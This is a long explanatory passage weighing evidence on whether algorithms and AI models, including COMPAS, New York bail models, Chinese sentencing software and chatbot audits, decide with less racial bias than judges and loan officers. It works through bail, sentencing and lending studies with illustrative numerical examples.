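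Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, offer a partial solution that needs only averages. They prove that a group faces a higher standard if it has both a lower approval rate and better results among those approved, provided that the groups' risks follow a fairly common statistical pattern. The test avoids the mistake in the bank example when this pattern holds. But the two signs often disagree. In Broward County, black defendants were less likely to get low scores, but those who did were rearrested more often than white defendants with low scores, so the test is inconclusive.

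### What a test of Lee's claim has to fix

The COMPAS dispute can't show whether AI is less biased than judges, because ProPublica and Northpointe compared the program's results for black and white defendants and never compared the program with a judge. Flores and colleagues recognized that this comparison matters, and argued that a risk tool could reduce racial bias from its current level even if the justice system that produced the data was biased. That may be true, but showing that COMPAS is calibrated doesn't establish it.

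Anyone testing Lee's claim should choose the measure before seeing the results, based on what the decision does to people. False positives are a sensible focus if a flag leads to jail, whereas false negatives matter more if it leads to help. Lee's claim about sentencing needs a different measure, because no later event shows whether a four-year sentence was correct. A researcher who compares sentences for similar defendants has to decide beforehand which facts make them similar. Including prior arrests among those facts could hide bias that began with the police.

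Measures of bias also depend on which cases they include. In bail studies particularly, leaving out detained defendants would distort the comparison, but nobody can observe whether they would have committed a new crime if released. Researchers have to estimate these missing outcomes instead of treating detention as proof of danger.

Finally, a human baseline has to specify which people are being measured and what information they have. Individual judges can have large biases that cancel out across a court, as the ten loan officers' biases did. Judges who have already seen a COMPAS score are a poor baseline for how judges decide without one. Later experiments have compared people with COMPAS on the same defendants, but the people were ordinary volunteers reading short descriptions, not judges in a courtroom with a full file.

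## Criminal justice: judges against algorithms

Most comparisons of judges with algorithms concern bail, because a bail judge makes a narrow decision. In New York City, a hearing usually lasts a few minutes. The judge looks at the charge and the defendant's criminal record and decides whether to release the defendant until trial. That decision should depend only on the risk of pretrial misconduct, such as missing a court date, and not on guilt or punishment. A program can predict the same risk from the same file, and for defendants who were released, court records later show whose prediction was right. Lee's claim is about sentencing, where no such check exists and there is much less evidence.

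### Outcomes nobody sees

A jailed defendant can't miss a court date, so the court never learns whether the judge was right to jail him, or whether a program that would have released him was wrong. Computer scientists call this the selective-labels problem. The paper *The Selective Labels Problem* points out that the defendants with known outcomes are not a random sample, because judges chose whom to release.

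Estimates of how jailed defendants would have behaved if released can be badly wrong when they rely only on the files. Suppose 100 young men have identical files. A judge releases the 60 whose families came to court and jails the 40 who came alone. Six of the 60 later miss a court date, so a program trained on these records gives everyone with this file a 10 percent risk. It predicts that releasing the other 40 would lead to four more missed dates. If men who come alone miss court 30 percent of the time, the true number is 12. The program seems to beat the judge only because the files don't record whose family came to court.

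Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) avoided part of this problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. New York assigns bail cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants, and lenient judges release many people whom strict judges would have jailed.

Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each get 1,000 defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 135 miss court, and the strict judge releases 800, of whom 108 do. The program then picks the 100 riskiest of the lenient judge's 900 to detain. Because all 900 were actually released, the court knows which of them missed court. If 45 of the 100 did, the remaining 800 include 90 who missed court. The program would then have released as many people as the strict judge, with 18 fewer missing court.

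This method can only test a program that jails more people than the lenient judge did. To find out what would happen if a program ranked every defendant afresh, the researchers also had to estimate outcomes for jailed defendants from those of released defendants with similar files. Their checks with lenient judges suggested that this didn't distort the results much, but it remains an assumption.

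"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" used 758,027 New York cases from 2008 to 2013 to compare judges' bail decisions with a program's predictions. The program's inputs included each defendant's age, charge and record, but not race or sex. Judges released nearly half of the defendants it ranked in the riskiest 1 percent, and more than half of those released then missed court. In a simulation, a court following the program could have jailed the same number of people and had 24.7 percent less crime, or jailed 41.9 percent fewer people with no more crime. "Crime" here mostly means missing court, the only risk that New York law told bail judges to consider. The simulation also showed reductions in other offences, including violent ones.

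The economist Ashesh Rambachan later analyzed 758,027 New York bail decisions and estimated that at least 20 percent of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions?* That figure is a share of judges, not of errors, so it doesn't support the article's claim that algorithms would be 20 percent more accurate. Rambachan stresses that replacing judges might not improve matters, depending on what the justice system is trying to achieve.

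### Who would be in jail

Sunstein cited the New York simulation when he called the algorithm "less biased" than judges, but the simulation's results by race give little support to that description. The table shows who would be in jail under three ways of deciding, each jailing the same number of people.

| Who decides | Change in missed court dates | Black share of people jailed | Hispanic share of people jailed |
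|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | none | 57.3% | 31.6% |
| Program, ranking by risk alone | −24.7% | 59.8% | 30.2% |
| Program, with equal release rates for every race | −23.0% | 48.8% | 33.2% |

If a program had ranked defendants only by risk, black and Hispanic defendants would have made up 90 percent of those jailed, compared with 89 percent under the judges. The study, which admirers often cite as proof that an algorithm can reduce crime and racial disparity together, shows this only for a program that someone adjusts by race. Equal release rates require a different risk cutoff for each group, which could count as disparate treatment. If a court were willing and legally able to use different cutoffs, most of the drop in missed court dates would remain.

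A defendant might reasonably care more about staying out of jail than about the racial mix of the people in it. Of every 1,000 people whom judges jailed, 573 were black. A court that used the program to jail 41.9 percent fewer people would jail 581. Even if 70 percent of them were black, that would be 407 black people, 166 fewer than before, although their share of those jailed would have risen.

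### How biased the judges are

The racial makeup of a jail isn't enough to show whether judges are biased if black and white defendants differ in risk. For *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Yang therefore compared black and white defendants whom judges in Miami and Philadelphia had only just decided to release. In the version published in 2018, these white defendants were more than 20 percentage points more likely than the black defendants to be arrested again before their case ended, which means judges took much bigger risks with white defendants. Bias was greater among inexperienced and part-time judges, and the researchers suspected that judges overestimated how dangerous black defendants were.

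That test can miss discrimination based on accurate predictions. Arnold and colleagues therefore wanted to compare release rates in New York for white and black defendants with the same potential for misconduct, which they defined as missing court or being arrested for a new crime. To do this, they needed to know what share of each group would commit misconduct if judges released everyone.

They estimated it by comparing judges who release different shares of defendants. Suppose judges who release 80 percent of black defendants find that 30 percent of those released commit misconduct, and judges who release 90 percent find that 33 percent do. Extending that trend to a judge who releases everyone gives 36 percent. With the real data, the estimates were 43.6 percent for black defendants and 34.6 percent for white defendants.

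New York's judges released white defendants 6.8 percentage points more often than black defendants. By the most conservative estimate in the 2022 version of the paper, differences in risk explained about a third of that. The other 4.2 points were a gap between white and black defendants who were equally likely to commit misconduct, and 87 percent of judges had a gap of this kind. It tended to be larger among stricter judges and smaller among newly appointed ones. In Miami and Philadelphia, inexperienced judges were the more biased ones, so experience doesn't seem to reduce bias reliably.

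Even this figure probably understates the inequality that black defendants face. Arnold and colleagues take each person's potential for misconduct as given, although heavier policing of black neighbourhoods may have raised the measured risk. They did this to isolate the judge's decision from what happened before it.

### The same test for an algorithm

Lee's argument requires comparing the 4.2 points with a figure for a machine, which Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021) estimate in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*. They trained a program on released defendants, using the charge and criminal history but leaving out race, ethnicity and sex. They then set its cutoff to release 73 percent of defendants, the same share as New York's judges released, and estimated its racial gap from 595,186 cases handled by 268 judges.

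The program recommended release for white defendants 7.9 percentage points more often than for black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. A simpler model, inspired by a risk tool that many American courts use, had a gap of 6.7 points. The judges' gap was 4.2 points, so by this measure the more sophisticated program was nearly twice as biased as they were. This comparison isn't in the 2021 paper, but it is reasonable because the city, the years, the share released and the definition of the gap are the same.

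That is the most direct evidence available on whether algorithms assess defendants with less bias than judges do, and it goes against Lee's claim. It isn't decisive, because all three gaps are estimates and the one for judges is the lowest of several. The judges also typically saw a release recommendation based on a local nonprofit's six-item checklist, so the human baseline is a judge with a simple risk tool.

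A plausible cause of the program's gap is that the same arrest record can indicate different levels of risk for different people. Two men may be equally likely to return to court, but if one grew up on a heavily policed street, he may have three old arrests for things the other did without getting caught. A program that never sees race or address will still rate the man with the arrests as a higher risk. A judge might do the same, or might discount the arrests.

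The gap was mostly among defendants who go on to commit misconduct. The published estimates imply that the program would release about 65 percent of the white defendants in this group but only 49 percent of the black ones. Among defendants who would not commit misconduct, the gap is roughly 1 to 3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Someone who worries only about jailing harmless people, as many critics of COMPAS do, might therefore consider the program nearly even-handed.

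*Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024) describes a possible fix, which is to measure how the inputs differ between white and black defendants with the same potential for misconduct, and remove those differences before the program makes its predictions. In the New York data, this eliminated the gap and made the predictions more accurate. The result supports Lee's belief that engineers can fix bias. But the fix required random assignment of judges, five years of records and difficult statistics, and an engineer who only deleted race from the data would have ended up with the 7.9-point gap.

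Changing what a court does with the scores may be easier. The Center for Court Innovation's *Beyond The Algorithm* (2019) describes a risk tool it built for research and tested on the records of 175,000 New York City defendants. If judges had followed the scores alone, they would have detained 22 percent of black, 16 percent of Latino and 10 percent of white defendants, according to Nonprofit Quarterly's *Study Finds Algorithms, Used Appropriately, Can Reduce Racial Disparities*. Fewer people would have been in jail than under the existing system, but the racial disparity would have been wider.

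The researchers preferred a mixed rule. Courts would release anyone charged with a misdemeanour or a non-violent felony, and judges would use the scores only for people charged with violent offences or domestic violence. In the simulation, this reduced detention by 51 percent, and the detention rate was 13 percent for both black and white defendants. Most of the improvement came from not jailing people for lesser charges, a policy that courts could adopt without software.

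### Volunteers against COMPAS

Unlike these studies, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid's *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018) tested people and a program on identical descriptions of the same defendants. Dressel and Farid took 1,000 of the Broward County defendants from the COMPAS dispute and wrote a short description of each, giving sex, age, current charge and criminal record. They paid 400 people recruited online to read 50 descriptions each and predict who would reoffend within two years.

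The average participant was right 62 percent of the time. When Dressel and Farid took the majority view of the 20 people who had read each description, accuracy rose to 67 percent, against 65 percent for COMPAS. Although participants weren't told anyone's race, the majority view wrongly predicted a new offence for 37 percent of the black defendants who didn't reoffend and 27 percent of the white ones. The figures for COMPAS on the same 1,000 people were 40 and 25 percent.

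The crowd's gap was thus 10 points and the program's was 15. With so few defendants, that difference could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that the program was fairer. Another group of participants, who were told the defendants' race, were about as accurate as the first, but their gap was wider, at about 14 points. Dressel and Farid matched the accuracy of COMPAS with a formula that used only the defendant's age and number of past offences, so those two facts seem to provide most of the useful information. They may also explain much of the racial gap in both the crowd's and the program's predictions.

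The experiment made prediction easier for people than it is in court. Participants found out after each answer whether they were right, so they could learn how common reoffending was. Judges rarely get feedback that quickly, and they never get it about the people they jail.

Lin, Jung, Goel and Skeem tested how much this mattered in *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism* (2020). Under conditions like those of the first experiment, they got nearly the same results, with people about as accurate as the algorithm. But algorithms did better on the three other sets of cases. The gap was especially large when participants got no feedback, and algorithms also did better when the descriptions contained more facts about each defendant. People seem to have trouble judging how much weight to give each extra fact.

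The article *Psychological AI* is therefore too sweeping when it states that COMPAS cannot predict more accurately than poorly paid online workers. That is true when people read short descriptions and get instant feedback, but real judges work with long files and little feedback, and algorithms did better under those conditions. However, judges have training and experience that the volunteers lacked. Lin and colleagues also mainly measured accuracy, and a more accurate predictor can still have the larger racial gap, as the New York programs did.

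### Lee's claim about sentencing

Lee claimed that AI already sentences more fairly and consistently than judges, but he named no court. China is the obvious place to look, because its courts and prosecutors have used software to recommend sentences on a large scale. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *China AI Justice Atlas* lists Xiao Baogong, a program that predicts sentences, and Shanghai's "206" system, which covers criminal cases from pretrial detention to sentencing.

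Chinese courts had a problem with noise, since similar crimes could bring very different sentences depending on the judge and the region. Software trained on past judgments is a natural response. *When Algorithms Meet Justice* (Wu and Lin, 2026), which draws on data from Shanghai's prosecutors, gives the best recent description of how it works. A prosecutor enters the details of a case into the 206 system, which uses more than 50 variables, including the suspect's employment history and whether the victim has forgiven him, to find similar past cases and recommend a sentence.

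Cases handled with the system took 23 percent less time. Judges accepted 75.8 percent of the sentencing recommendations that prosecutors made with it and 65.6 percent of those made without it. Wu and Lin also think the system makes sentencing more consistent and reduces arbitrary detention.

The acceptance rate can look like a measure of quality, but it tells us only that judges agreed. A system trained on past verdicts has learned what judges tend to do, so it would be surprising if they didn't agree with it more often. If judges had always given migrant workers longer sentences than local people for the same theft, a program that reproduced this exactly would get a very high acceptance rate. (Prosecutors may also have used the system more in routine cases, where judges would have accepted most recommendations anyway.)

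Some of the inputs could carry such a bias even if each looks reasonable. An employment record may reflect a person's background as much as his character. In China, victims often forgive a defendant after he has paid them compensation, which rich defendants can pay more easily. Software that gives every forgiven defendant the same sentence reduction is consistent, but it still favours the rich. Human judges may do the same, in which case the software has copied their practice without improving on it.

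Wu and Lin do not report whether sentences differed by sex, ethnicity or wealth, either for the system or for judges working without it. They warn that software trained on historical data may entrench the biases in that data. Other Chinese results measure different things, such as speed. Zheng (2026) reported in the South China Morning Post that in Shenzhen, where courts use a system built on language models, each judge handled an average of 744 cases in 2025, about 50 percent more than the year before.

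Rules that discourage judges from rejecting an AI system's recommendations can also make sentences more consistent, even if the recommendations are bad. China's Supreme Court requires judges to consult an AI system and explain in writing if they reject its advice, according to The Decoder, citing an earlier South China Morning Post report. Some courts' software sends an alert when a judge departs from the usual outcome. *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* (2026), from the European Chinese Law Research Hub, argues that judges now start from the recommended result and look for precedents to justify it, and that unusual cases suffer.

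Defence lawyers are best placed to find unfair recommendations, but Wu and Lin write that they have no access to the 206 system and often don't know that prosecutors are using it. Prosecutors may show its predictions to defendants to persuade them to plead guilty. According to the Oxford list, China has no dedicated legislation on AI in criminal proceedings.

The published evidence supports at most half of Lee's claim. Chinese software probably makes sentencing more consistent, but nobody has shown that it is fairer to any group than the judges were. Lee seems to treat agreement with past sentences as fairness, which is valid only if those sentences were fair.

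### Language models on the bench

Language models are the newest AI systems being considered for judges' work. *AI for China's Courts* (Sprick, 2026) describes one built for legal work, which China's Supreme People's Court introduced in November 2024. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have learned from a vast range of text, so they don't simply average the sentences one city's judges have imposed. Researchers can also give them the same cases they give people.

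The law professors Posner and Saran (2025) did this in *Judge AI*, using an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. The case was a simulated appeal by a defendant convicted of war crimes. Its four versions differed in whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. Of these two factors, only precedent should legally affect the ruling.

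GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, followed precedent and was unmoved by sympathy, whereas the federal judges responded to sympathy but not to precedent. Posner and Saran tried rewording GPT-4o's instructions to make it behave more like the judges, but this failed. Law students who had taken part in the same experiment as the judges also behaved like GPT-4o, so resistance to sympathy isn't unique to machines. Perhaps judges learn on the job to bend rules for people they feel sorry for.

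In a 2026 follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, the same two researchers asked GPT-5 and 61 federal judges which state's law applied in a car accident case. GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time, and the judges did so 52 percent of the time.

Both results fit Altman's description of AI as "dispassionate and unemotional" better than anything he cited. If judges feel more sympathy for defendants who resemble them, a decision-maker that ignores sympathy removes one source of bias between groups. But neither experiment measured such a bias, because neither tested how race or sex affects the result. The 31 judges were also split across four versions, so each version had only about eight. Running one model many times is like asking the same judge repeatedly, so it doesn't show what a different model would do.

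Sentencing is a harder test for this kind of formalism than an appeal with a correct answer. The law usually sets a range, such as three to five years, and lets the judge choose a sentence within it. Even a model that follows the law perfectly has to make that choice, and a bias from its training text could influence it.

Posner and Saran (2025) argue in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* that AI should support judges, not replace them or try to replicate all of human judgment. This is partly a disagreement with Lee about what counts as a defect. A judge who goes easier on a remorseful defendant is inconsistent by the standard of the experiment, but many people would call that mercy. The leniency becomes bias if the judge recognises remorse more readily in some groups than in others.

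### A trial that would settle it

The estimates of judges' bias come from real bail decisions, but every figure for what an algorithm would have done in New York comes from a simulation that assumes the court always follows the program. Real judges don't always follow a tool, though it can influence them strongly. Albright (2024) studied American courts that gave judges an algorithm's recommendations in some cases and not others, and found that a lenient recommendation made judges 50 percent more likely to be lenient in marginal cases. Dressel and Farid, Lin and colleagues, and Posner and Saran ran experiments outside court. The Chinese figures come from a tool in actual use, but they don't cover bias between groups.

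A bail court could settle much of the question without letting a program jail anyone. The judge would decide every case without seeing the program's recommendation. If the judge wanted to jail a defendant whom the program recommended releasing, a lottery would determine whether the defendant went free. If the judge released someone whom the program recommended jailing, the judge's decision would stand, and the court would see what happened.

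Suppose the judge wants to jail 80 black defendants whom the program would release. The lottery frees 40, and 28 of them stay out of trouble, which suggests that 56 of the 80 were harmless. The program would have jailed 60 other black defendants, and 30 of those stay out of trouble. Switching from the judge to the program would therefore keep 26 fewer harmless black people in jail. If the same calculation for white defendants gives 12, and there are 600 harmless black defendants and 700 harmless white ones in total, the rate of wrongful detention falls by 4.3 points for black defendants and 1.7 for white ones. The program would narrow the gap by 2.6 points. (The totals have to include people whom both the judge and the program would jail, and the court would need an estimate like that of Arnold and colleagues for them.)

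Such a trial would be controversial because it would free some people a judge thought dangerous. A court could exclude the most serious charges, but it would then learn nothing about those cases.

Random assignment can't show what the right sentence for a theft is, so Lee's own claim needs a different test. Researchers could prepare two versions of a few hundred real files, identical except that the defendant is a local resident in one and a rural migrant in the other. Judges who hadn't seen the software's recommendation would each sentence one version of a file, and the software would process both. The researchers would then calculate the average difference in months between sentences for migrants and locals, and compare the judges' difference with the software's. To detect bias through proxies such as compensation paid to the victim, they would also have to compare real sentences between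 the groups, after deciding in advance which facts may justify a longer sentence. A Chinese court could run the first part within months if it gave outsiders the access that defence lawyers don't have.

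## Lending: loan officers against algorithms

Lending is one of the better places to test whether software treats people more evenly than the staff it replaces. Researchers can eventually check a loan decision against whether the borrower repaid, whereas they have no comparable way to check whether a sentence for theft was right. Lenders also record most of what they knew when they decided.

A lender can disadvantage a group by refusing its members more often, charging them more, or misjudging them more often. Software can reduce one of these problems and worsen another. For example, it may approve more Black applicants but charge them higher interest, or predict defaults better overall but remain unreliable for people who have rarely borrowed.

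### Who gets a mortgage

In the United States, a lender typically starts by entering a mortgage application into an automated underwriting system. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, government-controlled companies that buy mortgages from lenders, each run one, and so does the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which insures loans to people with small deposits or low credit scores. The system estimates the risk of default from facts such as credit history, debts and savings, and recommends for or against the loan. It is not allowed to use race or neighbourhood. An underwriter at the lender then makes the decision and doesn't have to follow the recommendation.

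Researchers can therefore compare a human decision with a machine's recommendation on the same application. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2025) does this with confidential data that regulators collect. The 2024 working version, which gives the details, covers nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019. Lenders refused 18 percent of Black applicants and 8 percent of white applicants, a gap of about 9 percentage points before rounding. The table shows how much of the gap remains among increasingly similar applicants.

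| Applicants compared | Black–white gap in refusals | Hispanic–white gap in refusals |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 9 points | 3.1 points |
| Those with the same recommendation from the program | 4.3 points | 2 points |
| Those who also have similar credit scores, debts, deposits and incomes | 2 points | 1 point |

The programs' recommendations account for about half of the gap between Black and white applicants. Another quarter reflects stricter standards that lenders add, such as a higher minimum credit score. Underwriters who treat similar applicants differently by race therefore account for at most the remaining 2 points.

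Even if every lender had followed the programs, Black applicants would still have been refused about 9 percentage points more often than white applicants. Lenders turned down more people in every group than the programs would have, so with full automation more applicants of every race would have got a mortgage, but the gap between groups would not have narrowed.

The last 2 points may reflect prejudice, risks missing from the data, or both. Underwriters were more likely to reject a minority applicant whom the program had accepted, and more likely to approve a white applicant whom it had turned down, which suggests prejudice. But when Bhutta and colleagues ran the same comparison on the programs, which can't see race, they found that the programs recommended against Black applicants 1.5 points more often than against white applicants who looked identical in the data. The data must therefore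 lack something the programs use, perhaps savings. The lenders who were strictest with white applicants also had the largest unexplained gaps, and the most lenient had almost none, as one would expect if unrecorded risks explain part of the difference. For Hispanic and Asian applicants, however, the programs had almost no unexplained gap, so the comparison with the programs gives little reason to attribute the lenders' gaps for these groups to missing data.

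An earlier study, using data from the early 1990s, found an unexplained gap of about 8 percentage points for Black and Hispanic applicants. Automated underwriting spread between the two studies, but Bhutta and colleagues attribute the smaller gap they found to better compliance with fair lending law. They also found no clear sign that online lenders, whose customers never meet a loan officer, had smaller unexplained gaps than other lenders.

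These results rest on a narrow definition of bias, disparate treatment by the lender. The average Black applicant's credit score was more than 40 points below the average white applicant's, and the study takes those scores as given. If the scores are less accurate for some groups, the 9-point gap in the programs' recommendations is less justified than it appears.

### What borrowers pay

The most quoted finding in favour of algorithms concerns loan pricing, and the estimated effect became smaller before publication. The law professor Robert Bartlett and three finance economists studied mortgages that lenders sell to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. These companies take on the default risk and charge the lender a fee based mainly on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. If the fee is the same for two borrowers, default risk gives the lender no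 reason to charge one of them more interest.

The 2019 working paper version of *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) estimated that online lenders' algorithms discriminated 40 percent less than face-to-face lenders did. People still repeat that figure, but the published version reports a less favorable result. On loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, online lenders' racial gaps in interest rates were "similar" to those of other lenders. The gaps were smaller only on FHA loans issued from 2009 to 2015 and on FHA refinancing loans from 2018 and 2019. The estimated cost to Black and Hispanic borrowers also fell between the two versions, from $765 million a year to a little over $450 million.

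A program can charge one race more without any racial prejudice. The working paper suggested that both kinds of lender charge more where competition is weak or where borrowers are unlikely to shop around. A program that sets prices to maximise profit could easily learn to do this. If Black and Hispanic borrowers get fewer rival quotes, they will pay more, even though the program is never given their race.

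Researchers also disagree about how large the gap is. Borrowers can pay more upfront for a lower rate, so differences in interest rates may reflect that choice rather than discrimination. Using the confidential data, which include credit scores, Bhutta and colleagues found unexplained gaps of only 0.01 to 0.02 percentage points in interest rates. On a $200,000 loan, that is $1 or $2 a month, plus $40 to $80 in upfront fees. National Mortgage Professional's *New HMDA Data Shows Racial Disparities In Mortgage Lending Persist* reports that the FDIC, a US bank regulator, estimated a larger gap, with Black borrowers paying $1,583 more than similar white borrowers on an ordinary $200,000 home purchase loan and $542 more on an FHA loan.

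The same trade publication also ran a story titled *Fintech Mortgage Proven To Reduce Racial Bias In Lending*, based on a study from Case Western Reserve University and the American Enterprise Institute that found little or no racial gap in the terms online lenders offer. "Proven" is too strong, since Bartlett and colleagues found gaps as large online as elsewhere on loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The evidence that algorithms set fairer prices than loan officers is weak, as is any evidence that they set less fair ones.

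### Loans without risk

The best evidence for automation comes from a programme in which lenders had no reason to predict whether borrowers would repay. In spring 2020, the US government set up the Paycheck Protection Program to help small businesses survive the pandemic. Private lenders made the loans, but the government fixed the terms, set each loan at two and a half times the firm's monthly payroll, and guaranteed the full amount. Banks received far more applications than they could handle and had to choose whom to serve first.

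In *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024) predicted the race of business owners from their names and addresses for about 4.2 million of these loans. Black-owned firms received 26.5 percent of the loans from fintechs (online lenders with highly automated systems), 6.2 percent of those from the four largest banks and 3.3 percent of those from small banks. Fintechs made about a sixth of all the loans but more than half of those to Black-owned firms.

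Much of that difference comes from firms' size, location and industry rather than prejudice. Lenders earned 5 percent of any loan up to $350,000, so a $15,000 loan brought in $750 and a $150,000 loan $7,500, even though a clerk might spend the same time on each. Automated lenders could serve small firms profitably. Black-owned firms tend to be small, and many were in areas with few bank branches. Before any adjustment, a Black-owned firm was 40 percentage points more likely than other firms to get its loan from a fintech. When Howell and colleagues compared firms of the same size, place and industry, the difference fell to 12.1 points.

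Fintechs differ from banks in other ways too, so the researchers looked for cases where only the automation changed. Some smaller banks handed their loan processing to a software company partway through the programme. Compared with similar banks that didn't, the share of their loans that went to Black-owned firms rose by 6 percentage points, from a starting level of 4.4 percent. After controlling for loan size, location and similar factors, the rise was 4.3 points, which still nearly doubled the share.

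Data from Lendio, an online marketplace, made it possible to check whether Black owners simply preferred to apply online. Lendio sent about 280,000 completed applications to banks and fintechs nearly at random, and applicants had no say in where theirs went. Black-owned firms were as likely as other firms to get the loan at fintechs, but 3.9 percentage points less likely at conventional lenders. Black-owned firms whose applications went to conventional lenders were also 5.8 points more likely than other firms to end up with no loan from any lender.

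Automating a bank had a larger effect in places with more anti-Black prejudice, which the researchers measured partly by racist Google searches. Since the lenders faced no losses, they couldn't have been using race to guess at risk, so dislike or neglect is the most likely explanation. Although one of the researchers works for Ocrolus, a company that analyses loan documents for lenders and has an obvious interest in such results, the Lendio comparison is hard to dismiss.

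These lenders automated paperwork. Their software checked payroll records and kept applications moving, none of which required a risk score. This is strong evidence that taking people out of clerical decisions can remove bias, but very little evidence about software that predicts who will default.

### What loan examiners are paid for

Staff can also be biased because of how their employer rewards them. *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues, 2021) studied a British company that makes high-cost loans. The company assigned applications to examiners more or less at random, so the researchers could apply the marginal test that others have used on bail judges, with profit as the outcome. Among applicants near the cutoff, immigrants and older people earned the company more in the long run than others did, so examiners were holding them to a higher standard. This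 bias disappeared when the researchers used the short-run measure by which the company judged its examiners.

For example, suppose an examiner loses a bonus whenever a borrower misses a payment in the first two months. One applicant is short of cash and will pay the first instalment late, then repay everything with interest and borrow again. Another will pay on time and never borrow again. The company earns more from the first, but the examiner is better off approving the second. If immigrants are more often short of cash when they apply, the examiner will turn away too many of them, even without disliking immigrants.

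Replacing the examiner with a model would help only if the company also changed the goal. A model trained on early missed payments would copy the examiner's preference exactly, while one trained on long-run profit would have a reason to drop it. (Whether immigrants should welcome more approvals from a high-cost lender is another matter, since its profit is their expense.)

### A better model, a wider gap

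Lenders adopt machine learning mainly because it predicts default better than older formulas. In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) trained both kinds of model on US mortgages and found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the switch to machine learning. According to FinRegLab's summary of the same work, the new models would probably raise approvals in every group but could also raise average prices for Black and Hispanic borrowers.

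Both of those results can be true at once. Suppose an old formula gives 200 applicants the same 10 percent risk of default. A more flexible model separates them into 120 with a 5 percent risk and 80 with a 17.5 percent risk. Both models correctly predict 20 defaults in total, but the new one better identifies who is likely to default.

Now suppose that 150 of the applicants belong to group A and 50 to group B. Group A has 100 low-risk and 50 high-risk applicants, and group B has 20 low-risk and 30 high-risk. A bank that refuses anyone with a risk above 8 percent would have refused all 200 under the old formula. With the new model, it approves 67 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B. Both groups are better off, but their approval rates now differ by 27 percentage points. If a bank instead lends to everyone and charges according to risk, group B pays more, because its average estimated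 risk rises from 10 to 12.5 percent while group A's falls to about 9.2 percent.

Fuster and colleagues distinguish two ways a flexible model could produce this result. It might find real patterns in risk that the old formula was too crude to capture, or it might use applicants' details as proxies for group membership. Engineers can at least try to prevent the use of proxies. But if the patterns are real, the model is doing what the bank bought it to do, and anyone who objects to the result has to object to pricing by risk.

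The new model is as well calibrated as the old formula, which had equal approval rates only because it refused every applicant.

### Thin credit records

A model can also be worse at judging one group because it has less data on its members. *How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) found that American credit scores predict default less precisely for minority and low-income applicants. The "noise" in the title is this imprecision, not variation between decisions on the same file. The main cause was thin files, which show few past loans or accounts, rather than a badly fitted formula.

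Suppose 80 of every 100 applicants in each of two groups would repay. Group A has long credit records, so the model can separate 75 people with a 96 percent chance of repaying from 25 with a 32 percent chance. Group B has thin records, so the model can only separate 40 people with a 90 percent chance from 60 with a chance of about 73 percent. The mistakes then depend on where the bank sets its cutoff.

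| Minimum chance of repaying | Mistake | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | Good borrowers refused | 8 | 44 |
| 85% | Defaulters approved | 3 | 4 |
| 70% | Good borrowers refused | 8 | 0 |
| 70% | Defaulters approved | 3 | 20 |

Although the model has no prejudice, both groups are equally creditworthy, and its percentages are correct for both, it still makes more mistakes about group B at either cutoff. A strict bank turns away more than half of group B's good borrowers. A lenient bank approves all of them, but if it prices by risk, 44 of them pay extra because the model can't distinguish them from 16 people who will default.

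The strict bank's mistake also tends to last. People who can't borrow don't build a repayment record, so their credit files are just as thin the next time they apply. The bank also faces the selective-labels problem, because it never finds out that the 44 good borrowers it refused would have repaid.

This complicates both sides of Lee's argument, because a loan officer reading the same thin file would have no more information than the model, and a better model wouldn't help much. Adding more people with thin files to the training data wouldn't help much either, because the bank needs more facts about each person. Blattner and Nelson estimated that making scores equally precise for everyone would remove about half of the disparity in mortgage approvals for disadvantaged groups.

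In the past, a loan officer could have phoned an applicant's landlord to ask about rent payments. Software can also take these into account, and Fannie Mae has since added them to what its system considers, according to Bhutta and colleagues. The phone data collected by lenders that Lee has backed might serve the same purpose, though they can also reveal a person's sex or ethnicity.

### Language models as underwriters

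Researchers have tested chatbots on mortgage decisions, though banks haven't generally used them for this. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) ran an audit study on eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. They took 1,000 real applications from 2022 and made six copies of each, varying only the applicant's race (Black or white) and credit score. They then asked each model whether to approve the loan and at what interest rate.

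GPT-4 Turbo, the OpenAI model tested most, approved Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often than otherwise identical white applicants and set their interest rates about a third of a percentage point higher. Lowering a white applicant's credit score by 120 points would have reduced the chance of approval by the same amount, and lowering it by about 30 points would have raised the interest rate by the same amount. The gaps were wider for applicants with poor credit. All eight models set higher rates for Black applicants, but they varied a great deal on approvals, partly because one model approved everybody.

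A lawful mortgage system would not be told the applicant's race. When Bowen and colleagues replaced it with names that most Americans associate with one race, the approval gap shrank to 1.3 percentage points and the difference in interest rates to a tenth of a percentage point. When the applicant's city was the only clue to race, a smaller difference in rates remained. So the models picked up race from indirect clues, but the effect was much weaker than when they were told it directly.

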